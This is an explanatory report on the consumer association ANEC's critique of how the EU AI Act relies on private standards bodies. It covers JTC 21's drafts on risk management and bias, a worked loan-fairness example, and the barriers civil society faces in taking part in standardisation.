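# ANEC's critique of harmonised standards as protection for fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

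## How the AI Act uses harmonised standards, and ANEC's place in writing them

The association ANEC represents European consumers in the bodies that write technical standards. Since July 2021 it has criticised the way the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act relies on those bodies. The Act states in general terms what a risky AI system must achieve, and the standards bodies, which are private organisations, write the detail. The EU developed this method for the safety of goods such as toys and machinery, and ANEC considers it ill-suited to requirements that concern fundamental rights, ethics or society. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, including non-discrimination, privacy and consumer protection.

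The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment or law enforcement, or in certain products that EU law already regulates. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, rather than on the deployer, which uses it professionally. The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

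### The New Legislative Framework

The method dates from 1985, when European legislators adopted the New Approach to product law. They began to set only essential requirements, the general legal duties that a product must meet, and left the technical detail to European standards. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write those standards. They are the three private bodies that EU law recognises as the European standardisation organisations (ESOs). A 2008 revision renamed the method the New Legislative Framework (NLF). A manufacturer whose product meets the requirements puts the CE mark on it and may sell it throughout the EU.

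A harmonised standard is one that the ESOs write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For example, EU law says that a toy for children under three must have no part small enough to swallow or inhale. Engineers turned that requirement into a test in a European standard, under which a toy fails if any part fits wholly inside a small cylinder of fixed dimensions.

The EU chose to model the AI Act on product safety law. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this with the EU's other recent digital laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which do not follow that model. Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to run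 a quality management system.

### From Article 9 to the Official Journal

Risk management is a useful example because it is the requirement that brings fundamental rights most directly into engineering. Article 9 requires a provider to identify the foreseeable risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, test those measures, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article does not list the risks or set a numerical limit on acceptable remaining risk.

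The Commission begins by issuing a standardisation request, a formal decision asking the ESOs to write standards for a given law. The request for AI is addressed to CEN and CENELEC, which may refuse it. The one now in force is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). For Article 9, it calls for specifications that cover every element of the article. It also defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and requires a process that runs throughout the system's life. How much a standard should then prescribe is a matter of judgment. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, does not expect a standard to dictate how each risk in each system is treated, but does expect clear requirements on processes and outcomes. The paper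 also lists fundamental rights among the elements that drafters must add even when they start from existing product-safety standards.

CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in JTC 21, the joint committee they set up for AI in June 2021. Experts join mainly through their national standards bodies and write the text in working groups. Working Group 2 handles risk management. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. These officials explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

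The working group finished its draft, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for a first look, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. Article 9 does not specify the acceptable level of risk, but the draft offers methods for determining whether a provider's measures have reached it.

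The next stage is public enquiry, when anyone with an interest may comment on the draft and the national standards bodies vote on it. The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to the national bodies in May 2026. To pass, a draft must meet one threshold for the number of members in favour and another for their votes weighted by population.

Normally the working group then revises the text and the national bodies hold a second, formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC relaxed this rule to speed up the AI standards. Under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote. The committee then deals with the enquiry comments after publication, in the next version of the standard. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.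 It disadvantages anyone whose main chance to influence a text is to comment on it, since the version that providers first use may not reflect a good objection made during the enquiry.

Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission assesses whether it satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover and, if so, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Annex Z of each standard matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. If the European Parliament or a member state later objects to the standard, the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

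### What citation changes

Citing a standard in the Official Journal creates a presumption of conformity, which means that an AI system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The provider can point to the standard instead of having to show that its own methods satisfy the Act, and an authority that doubts the system has to prove the failure. The European Commission's public questions and answers and ANEC's 2025 factsheet, *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*, both describe this effect as a shift in the burden of proof.

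The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a system that follows a cited standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on human oversight. A draft standard creates no presumption. The European Commission maintained in its reply to the Ombudsman that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal.

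Harmonised standards are also legally voluntary, so a provider may demonstrate compliance by other means. Few will want to if ANEC is right that the presumption of conformity gives AI companies a strong incentive to rely on the standards. The Commission's account supports this expectation, since it names private companies seeking legal certainty as the main users of harmonised standards. Many providers will therefore probably work from the standards rather than the Act.

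### The requests of 2023 and 2025, and the standards they have produced

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and CEN and CENELEC accepted the request. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. The JRC attributed the slow pace to difficulty agreeing on new projects and their scope, which at times tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees.

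On 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed the first request and replaced it with one that matched the final text of the Act. The new request covered the same ten technical areas, from risk management to conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the rules). Its deadline was 31 August 2025, about ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed it by a wide margin. According to Longterm Wiki, the first public enquiry on any of the standards dates from 30 October 2025. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

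Its wording shows a product-safety instrument being used for a wider purpose than it was designed for. One recital credits harmonised standards with protecting health, safety and the environment, the usual concerns of product law, but omits fundamental rights. The annex refers to those rights repeatedly. In it, the European Commission requires alignment with the NLF "without prejudice" to the Act's additional aims, such as a high level of protection of fundamental rights. The Commission also instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and to report on how they have ensured that the standards conform with those rights.

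JTC 21 uses international standards for some subjects, and adopting them wholesale could have saved time. But the Commission ruled this out for quality management after finding that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, had a fundamentally different concept of risk from the Act's. According to the JRC, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people the system affects.

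The table below lists the main standards. Most entries are based on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's standards authority issued in July 2026, and on the February ETUC newsletter. The dates of the logging and cybersecurity drafts come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

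| Standard | Subject | Requirement in the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | Article 17 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 | In preparation, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Article 10 | In preparation, July 2026 |
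| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Draft of 1 July 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (joint international project) | Article 12, in part | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; in preparation, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | In preparation, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | In preparation, July 2026 |
| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Final working-group draft due at the Commission, February 2026 |
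| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 | Draft of 1 July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Article 43 | In preparation, July 2026 |

The numbering of the 18229 series changed during 2026. In February, a single Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, the committee had split the old Part 1 into three. The Luxembourg sheet, which lists only major standards, has no entry for accuracy and robustness.

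Only EN 18286 has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the citation in October. EN 18286 governs how a provider organises its work. The standards that most directly concern the rights of the people affected, on risk, data, bias and human oversight, were all still drafts in July.

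The Luxembourg sheet also lists a project relevant to ANEC's argument, on impact assessment in the context of EU fundamental rights. It is the only JTC 21 title on the sheet that mentions those rights. JTC 21 is preparing it as a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. The JRC notes that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity.

### ANEC

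ANEC, the European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation, dates from 1995 and has its secretariat in Brussels. It is open to national consumer organisations from 34 countries. The EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) fund it, and its national members contribute in kind. The EU's operating grant averages €1.37 million a year for all of ANEC's standardisation work, including AI. ANEC owes its place in the system it criticises, and much of its budget, to EU law.

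That law is Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation. Its Annex III sets the criteria for four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms or societal interests: ANEC for consumers, ETUC for workers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards, and Small Business Standards. (Annex III of the AI Act is a separate list of high-risk uses.) The status gives ANEC the right to send a representative to any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group, to propose and comment on text, and to give an opinion on whether a standard should pass. ANEC has no vote, and the national standards bodies and committees take the final decisions. If a working group rejects a consumer argument, ANEC can still succeed only if enough of those bodies and committees support it.

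ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. In April 2025 it added a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, with money from the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic initiative. Its sister organisation BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, mainly lobbies the EU institutions on legislation and policy, while ANEC works on the standards that fill in the law's details. Both took positions on the Act, and BEUC backs ANEC's efforts to open standardisation to civil society.

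ANEC argues that an AI system's effects depend on who uses it, for what purpose and in what context, so applying fundamental rights to it requires more than technical decisions. The Act leaves many of these decisions to standards committees (it does not define unwanted bias, for example), and ANEC says industry supplies the vast majority of the committees' experts. The presumption of conformity then gives the committees' decisions legal effect. ANEC therefore wants wider participation, limits on the presumption, and a fallback to common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission itself adopts where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

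Its main texts on the subject, with some related projects and notices, are these:

- **1 September 2020:** ANEC (2020) answers a Commission consultation held before the Act. It supports mandatory requirements for all AI applications, stricter ones for high-risk uses, and new consumer rights. It accepts standards as an aid to risk assessment and raises no objection to them.
- **July 2021:** comments on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the first statement of the critique.
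- **2022–2024:** a project with BEUC, with funding from the Mercator Foundation, to get consumers' interests into AI standards, including a guide for civil society groups on how to join the work.
- **2025:** the factsheet *How can standards help consumers trust AI?*
- **October 2025:** training for civil society on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards, and work on a checklist for use in public enquiries.
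- **Mid-2026:** CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice on EN 18286 that describes ANEC's experts as contributors from the beginning.

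## Whether a technical standard can settle a question of fundamental rights

The fullest early statement of ANEC's objection is in BEUC's *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), whose chapter on standards the two organisations wrote together. They returned to the argument in January 2024 in a paper on reforming EU standardisation, ANEC and BEUC's *For a ‘Standardisation Governance Act’* (2024). Set out as premises, it runs like this:

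1. The Act leaves important terms open, such as what counts as bias (Article 10) and when a system is "sufficiently transparent" (Article 13).
2. The committee writing a harmonised standard has to fill those terms in.
3. Filling them in means interpreting a fundamental right.
4. Standards bodies have neither the democratic mandate nor the expertise to do that.
5. Legislators should therefore decide these matters in the law itself.

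The 2021 chapter describes the result as "a de facto regulation by private bodies". *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU’s Artificial Intelligence*, which the digital rights network EDRi wrote with ANEC and the European Disability Forum, credits this remark to ANEC alone. But it cites the BEUC paper as the source, so the remark belongs to both ANEC and BEUC.

### What the adopted Act leaves open

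ANEC and BEUC took their examples from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have required providers to examine their data "in view of possible biases" without specifying which biases. The adopted Article 10 specifies biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and it requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 13 changed less, and still requires a system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

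The first premise is therefore weaker for bias than it was in 2021, because a provider can now look to EU equality law. But that law mostly provides a test. A practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage may be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Courts apply this test to the facts of a dispute, but an engineer has to design the system before any dispute arises. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, still conclude that the adopted Act leaves difficult normative questions about bias to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

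Those bodies may decline to answer them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) predicted that neither the Act nor its standards would resolve the legal and political questions that the essential requirements raise. The draft standard on risk management fits that prediction, since it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels (StandICT.eu, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*). Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), which includes interviews with JTC 21 experts, finds that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general, and that the texts then largely repeat the ethical principles they were supposed to make usable.

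This is a good objection to the second premise, but it does little to address ANEC's concern. If the standard leaves the acceptable level open, the provider chooses it, and once the Commission has cited the standard, the provider can claim a presumption of conformity for having followed the process. A private party still makes the decision, though it is now the AI company instead of the committee.

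### An illustration with 200 loan applicants

A hypothetical example with numbers makes it easier to judge whether defining a term like "bias" amounts to interpreting a right. A bank uses AI to decide on loans, which is a high-risk use under the Act because the system assesses creditworthiness. Of 100 applicants in group A, 60 would repay, and of 100 in group B, 40 would. The system predicts perfectly who would repay. It can approve exactly those people, or it can approve equal numbers from each group, taking those who would repay first.

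| Approved in A and B | Sound applicants refused | Unsound applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | None | None |
| 40 and 40 | 20 in A | None |
| 50 and 50 | 10 in A | 10 in B |
| 60 and 60 | None | 20 in B |

The first option produces no errors, but approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. Each of the other options equalises the rates but produces 20 errors. If the bank approves *k* people in each group, with *k* between 40 and 60, it refuses 60 − *k* sound applicants in A and accepts *k* − 40 unsound ones in B. These errors always total 20, so the bank can only choose who bears them.

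Statisticians use several measures of fairness between groups. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and equalised odds also requires equal rates among those who would not. Approving 60 applicants in A and 40 in B satisfies the last two but not demographic parity. Approving 50 in each group satisfies demographic parity, but only 83% of the applicants in A who would repay get a loan, compared with all of those in B. Approving 60 in each group satisfies both demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but it fails equalised odds because the bank lends to a third of the applicants in B who would not repay and to none of those in A. CEN-CENELEC's technical report on bias, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), covers these measures in consecutive sections.

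Predicting repayment and counting the errors under each option are technical tasks, but choosing an option is not. The predictor in the example is already perfect, so better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Rights can also conflict with each other, since lending to people in B who cannot repay may widen access to credit but harm those borrowers as consumers. The figure of 40 could reflect past discrimination, for example in wages, and whether a bank should correct for that is a question about justice. The third premise therefore holds in this example, because writing a standard that specifies which option banks must use would mean taking a position on what non-discrimination requires.

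A standard could stop short of this. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue that standards can usefully define measures of fairness and methods for testing, but should never say which definition suits a given use, how much unfairness is tolerable, or how to trade fairness against performance. They want regulators and judges to settle those points in context. They say setting a threshold would be like fixing an acceptable level of discrimination. One of their examples is COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending, which penalised African Americans according to one fairness criterion but was fair according to another.

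Gornet and Maxwell's distinction between measuring and choosing is helpful, but the two overlap. They describe measures for facial recognition that can lead to different conclusions about the same system. One kind compares the groups on which the system performs best and worst, and small changes in the parameters can overturn its result. Another kind averages across all groups and is steadier, but it can hide very poor performance for one of them. A committee that prescribed only the average would therefore affect whom the test protects. If it listed every known measure instead, it would avoid that choice, but companies could then publish whichever one made their systems look best, as Gornet and Maxwell expect them to do.

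### The draft standard on bias

JTC 21's standard on bias is prEN 18283. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project entry from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of the model. Its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" under their own specification of the system.

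In the loan example, that wording gives the two companies considerable control. The 60–40 result would count as bias if the bank's specification called for equal approval rates, but not if it called for accurate prediction. The phrase does not mention what the applicants want. However, "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and the scope is set "in the context of the AI Act", so a provider could hardly escape the ban on unlawful discrimination by leaving it out of a specification.

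This scope statement names no preferred fairness measure and no threshold. That suggests the drafters have stayed on the safer side of Gornet and Maxwell's line, although a scope statement is weak evidence of what a standard requires. According to Davis and Schmidt, the drawback is that a standard on bias may be too vague to guide anyone, though a prescriptive one may not suit the variety of AI systems and of values in society.

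### Delegation, mandate and expertise

The Commission denies that it hands over political decisions. ANEC and BEUC quote its 2015 guidance, under which a standardisation request "does not delegate political powers" to the ESOs but recognises their technical role. This is formally right, since the Commission writes the request and assesses the finished standard. A source that ANEC and BEUC used in 2021 also partly supports the Commission. They quoted an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice, in the James Elliott case, as calling standardisation a "legislative delegation in favour of a private standardisation body". But in the passage that BEUC reproduces in a footnote, the same Advocate General says the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, which makes the delegation supervised and milder than the 2021 chapter suggests.

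Supervision works best when the supervisor has something to compare the standard with. If a committee chose equality of opportunity for credit, the Commission could check that choice against Article 10 and find nothing that clearly permits or prohibits it. It would have to accept the committee's judgment or use its own, though neither body is the legislature. ANEC and BEUC propose to address this earlier by making binding a recital of Regulation 1025/2012 which says that legal requirements should be precise enough for the ESOs not to misinterpret them. They also want the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, to check each proposal before the Commission issues it. *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, maintains instead that the regulation's principles and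 content need no change and that the problems lie in how the EU implements it.

The evidence on expertise mostly favours ANEC. Industry supplies most of the experts, and Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists who were already under pressure to deliver. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with providers, deployers and independent experts in areas such as education, employment and asylum. FRA reports that many people working on high-risk AI do not know how to assess or mitigate risks to rights systematically.

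That finding is also the most practical argument against keeping rights out of standards, because people who do not know how to assess a risk need a method, and an article of law rarely contains one. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) makes a similar argument on legal grounds. Ho-Dac, a law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards committee, argues that because the Act requires providers to reduce risks to fundamental rights, a standard that claims to support the Act must reflect those risks. The standard should give providers techniques for anticipating how their systems may affect people, but it need not balance one right against another. Ho-Dac accepts the criticism that standards bodies are closed and undemocratic, but wants the EU to fix those problems rather than leave rights out of standards.

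Data protection, a Charter right, offers a precedent. In 2022 the ESOs adopted EN 17529, a standard on privacy by design and by default. Ho-Dac notes that nobody expects the Official Journal to cite it for the General Data Protection Regulation, so it offers companies a method but no presumption of conformity. This suggests that the danger ANEC describes comes more from the legal effect of harmonised standards than from the presence of rights in a technical text.

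The fifth premise, that legislators should decide, goes further than the other four justify. If sound, those four show that a standards committee should not make the final decision, but not that the legislature must make it. Legislators could forbid certain outcomes or require a particular fairness measure for credit, and BEUC did ask for more detailed rules on discrimination. But no parliament can consider every use of AI in advance, and courts normally settle the meaning of open terms in rights law case by case.

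*The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation* (Micklitz, 2023), a study commissioned by ANEC and BEUC, also stops short of rejecting standards. It starts from the premise that there is no viable alternative to technical standards and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise. It deliberately leaves aside the fundamental critique of the Commission's approach. It considers "red lines on standardisability", meaning limits on what standards may cover, and drafts a Standardisation Governance Act. Under a disclaimer, the opinions are the author's and not the position of ANEC or BEUC, but the two organisations used the name Standardisation Governance Act for their own proposal six months later.

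### How ANEC's position has shifted

ANEC's position on how far standards should deal with fundamental rights has changed. In its first comments on the proposal, in July, ANEC (2021) expected European standards to "specifically address European values and fundamental rights" instead of simply adopting international texts, and gave privacy by design as an example of how they could. By October, in a chapter written with BEUC, it said that harmonised standards must not "define or apply" fundamental rights.

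The joint paper with EDRi and the European Disability Forum takes the strongest position, stating that fundamental rights "should not be subject to technical standardisation". Yet it also calls for standards that build in privacy and data protection by design, and both are Charter rights. The paper is undated but probably appeared in 2022, since it describes the Commission's standardisation strategy of February 2022 as new.

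In January 2024 ANEC and BEUC settled on a narrower formula. They proposed that Regulation 1025/2012 should bar harmonised standards from four domains:

- the definition or legal interpretation of ethical values
- the definition or legal interpretation of Charter rights
- matters of religion or ideology
- the domain of the social partners (employers and trade unions)

The two organisations took inspiration for their proposal from DIN 820-1, the German standards body's rules on what standardisation is for. Parts of EU practice already resemble the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) reported that some standardisation requests forbid harmonised standards from defining legally relevant terms that the legislation leaves undefined. In the loan example, the 2024 formula would rule out a standard that specified which option satisfies the right to non-discrimination, but probably not one that set out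 how to calculate all the measures. The two organisations concede that the line between a technical and a legal matter "can be fine".

In 2025, ANEC worked on the assumption that standards would deal with rights in some way. In April it held a webinar with the Fundamental Rights Agency, *How can AI standards deal with the risks to Fundamental Rights* (2025). The rest of the title raised the question of whether such rights could be standardised at all, and according to the invitation, those involved in the drafting disagreed. In October, ANEC presented a checklist for testing any AI standard against fundamental rights, during drafting or after publication, at the webinar *Fundamental Rights and AI Standards* (2025), which included a case study on financial services.

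Most of these statements are consistent if ANEC means that standards must respect rights and may turn settled law into design requirements, but that standards committees may not decide what a right requires. The July 2021 comments, the 2024 formula and the checklist fit that reading. The word "apply", used in October 2021, does not, because a standard on privacy by design applies a right. The joint paper's blanket sentence does not fit either, unless it was meant more narrowly than it is worded.

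ANEC's 2025 factsheet says that defining and applying rights takes wider decisions that depend on context, but it also asks for standards with "clear and measurable requirements". These positions are compatible for logging or documentation. They are harder to reconcile for bias, because a standards committee can hardly write a measurable requirement without choosing how to measure bias, and ANEC wants to keep that kind of choice away from committees.

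### Impact assessments by deployers

The joint paper with EDRi also proposed requiring deployers to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, to deal with risks that standards for providers would miss. Many harms arise from the setting in which a system is used, and its provider cannot foresee them all. The three organisations argued that the Act's reliance on standards made this duty necessary. The Commission's proposal did not include it, but the European Parliament introduced it during the negotiations.

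Article 27, as adopted, is narrower than the demand. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how, for how long and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, and the specific harms it could cause. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what they will do if the harms occur, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. A private company that screens job applicants with AI is not covered unless it provides public services, even though recruitment is a high-risk use.

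Article 27 would cover the bank in the loan example. The bank would have to consider what each option means for applicants in both groups, which brings the judgment closer to the people affected, as the joint paper intended. But Article 27 does not say which option is acceptable or require the bank to get approval first, so a private company still makes the decision.

Deployers will also need a method for carrying out impact assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have produced a five-phase method, aimed mainly at public authorities, according to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*. Gornet and Maxwell suggest that standards could harmonise how organisations carry out these assessments. JTC 21's planned technical report on impact assessment would be a step towards this.

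## Who takes part in writing the standards

Even a standard that only prescribes how to measure bias can favour some people over others, so it matters who writes it. ANEC and BEUC distinguish between access to a standards committee, which a consumer organisation has once it is admitted, and effective participation, which means it can also change the result. The distinction has a legal basis in Article 5 of Regulation 1025/2012, which requires the ESOs to encourage and facilitate the "effective participation" of consumer and other societal organisations. ANEC and BEUC argue that this has not happened. They say civil society plays a marginal part in the work and its views are often ignored.

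ANEC has had more success with ordinary products. It says that it led work on revising the European safety standards for household appliances such as toasters and vacuum cleaners, and that its contribution was essential in making them cover safe use by children, older people and people with disabilities. Consumers can therefore influence some standards, but several features of the system make this harder for AI.

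### Barriers to effective participation

Most experts need a national standards body to nominate them to JTC 21, and they contribute on its behalf. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, a civil society group can also work through ANEC or become a partner or liaison organisation, mostly as an observer without a vote. The conditions for liaison status exclude groups without a network of members, however expert they are.

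Since July 2023, only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have decided whether to adopt standards requested by the Commission. Each body forms its position in a mirror committee, a national group that follows the European work, so ANEC has to find allies in those committees. Consumer groups' right to join them varies by country, and some national bodies charge a fee.

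The time needed to take part is a bigger burden than the fees. JTC 21 has five working groups, each of which may meet a couple of times a week, and experts have to read and comment on drafts between meetings. ANEC estimated in 2024 that an organisation would need three full-time AI experts to follow the AI Act standards alone. The workload is hard on everyone involved. According to ETUC, JTC 21 issued a paper in March 2025 with tips on managing the stress it causes. But companies can usually spare more staff than civil society groups, and the two compete for the few people who understand both AI and standardisation.

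In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited its own 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, which found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs of the Annex III organisations. But those costs are for the work they do now, and ANEC's complaint is about the work it cannot afford to do. The evaluation also listed the length and cost of the process and a lack of skills among the difficulties these organisations still face.

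CEN and CENELEC's confidentiality rules make it harder to get outside advice, because working documents must stay inside the participating bodies. A consumer expert who wants advice from an anti-discrimination group on a draft clause about bias can ask specific questions but cannot send the text. Drafts become public only at the enquiry stage, for about 12 weeks, when it is late to object to their basic approach. Even then, some national bodies charge for access or do little to announce the enquiry.

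CEN and CENELEC can also hand the drafting to the international bodies ISO and IEC, under the Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements. No equivalent of Article 5 applies there, and ANEC and BEUC say civil society is even less represented. Citing a CEN-CENELEC report of January 2023, they say over 34% of CEN's standards and 74% of CENELEC's, harmonised or not, are identical to international ones. In mid-2023, about 55% of CENELEC's harmonised standards were identical to IEC publications (721 were identical, 194 drew on them and 399 had no link to them). ISO had drafted a little over a quarter of CEN's harmonised standards.

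This last barrier matters less for the AI Act than the catalogue figures suggest, because the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management and JTC 21 is writing most of the main standards itself. ISO and IEC lead the exception, one of the two drafts on logging.

Others also report the barriers that ANEC describes. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed people involved in AI standardisation for its 2023 study, and most of the experts described prohibitive obstacles to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time required, the opacity of the process and industry's dominance. The sample was small, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts are generally not public.

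### Does industry dominate JTC 21?

ANEC's claim that industry supplies the vast majority of the experts probably predates the AI Act's adoption in 2024, because the web page it appears on still refers to "the future AI Act". The Ada Lovelace Institute also reported in 2023 that most of JTC 21's working group experts were company employees. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a report on AI standardisation in January 2025 and later complained to the Ombudsman that the work was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

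The Commission's answer relies on a survey that JTC 21's group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts. If that is right, the claim of an overwhelming industry majority is out of date.

But the survey does not establish whether most of the committee's participants come from outside industry. ETUC reported 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, about 75%, and cautioned that the sample may not be representative. The Commission gives the share from outside industry only as "more than half". If that meant 74 of the 146 respondents, and all 49 people who did not reply worked for industry, industry would have 121 of the 195 participants, or 62%. To guarantee a majority of the whole committee, the other groups would have needed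 at least 98 respondents, about two-thirds of those who answered.

The category of "independents" is also questionable because an independent consultant may advise AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants consultants to disclose their clients. Outsiders cannot easily check for such ties because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission says it has no official statistics on the interests the experts represent.

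Even a complete count of experts would not measure their influence. A company employee who attends every meeting and a volunteer who attends one a month each count as one expert, and neither casts a national body's vote. The Commission defends a central role for industry, arguing that the work needs its technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include many industry experts, but a weaker one for letting them decide questions on which companies and consumers have opposing interests, such as how much evidence of fairness a provider must produce.

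### Attempts to widen participation

JTC 21 created its inclusiveness group in January 2023 on the initiative of ETUC and Small Business Standards. ETUC has chaired it since then, and Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined as co-chair in early 2025. The group meets monthly and helps produce the public newsletter on AI standards, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. After the 2025 survey, the group also proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive, but these are on the platform that only registered users can open.

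Small Business Standards, an Annex III organisation, holds an influential post as leader of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. However, it represents small companies, some of which sell AI themselves. The Commission also names the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm Audit as active participants. The Environmental Coalition on Standards, by contrast, seems mainly to monitor the work.

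Events have also brought in outside knowledge. A workshop in April 2025 collected civil society's views on the risk management standard. ANEC's webinar with the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) that month drew 78 people, and the two organisations presented FRA's findings on high-risk AI at another webinar in February 2026. These events can inform the experts who write and comment on drafts, but webinar speakers have no say over the text.

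ANEC's task force is better suited to addressing the problem of national votes. Its members come from Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, and ANEC planned for them to work at national as well as European level. The standards bodies of all eight countries can vote on the AI Act standards. Philanthropic funding can pay for quick training, but following a standard to completion takes years. ETUC described the task force as a pilot that would run until the end of 2025, and most of the drafts were still unfinished in mid-2026.

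### The course of EN 18286

The public enquiry on EN 18286, the quality management standard, closed at the end of January 2026, and according to ETUC the draft missed both voting thresholds. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed responses, and a five-day meeting in London was scheduled for March to consider requests to revisit them. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, and it was cited in the Official Journal in October.

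The failed vote shows that national bodies do not simply approve what a working group sends them. It does not show whose objections they shared, because a company that found the draft too demanding and a consumer group that found it too weak could both have wanted it rejected. The failure did help everyone who had commented, because it ruled out the accelerated procedure and so gave the committee reason to deal with the comments before publication rather than after.

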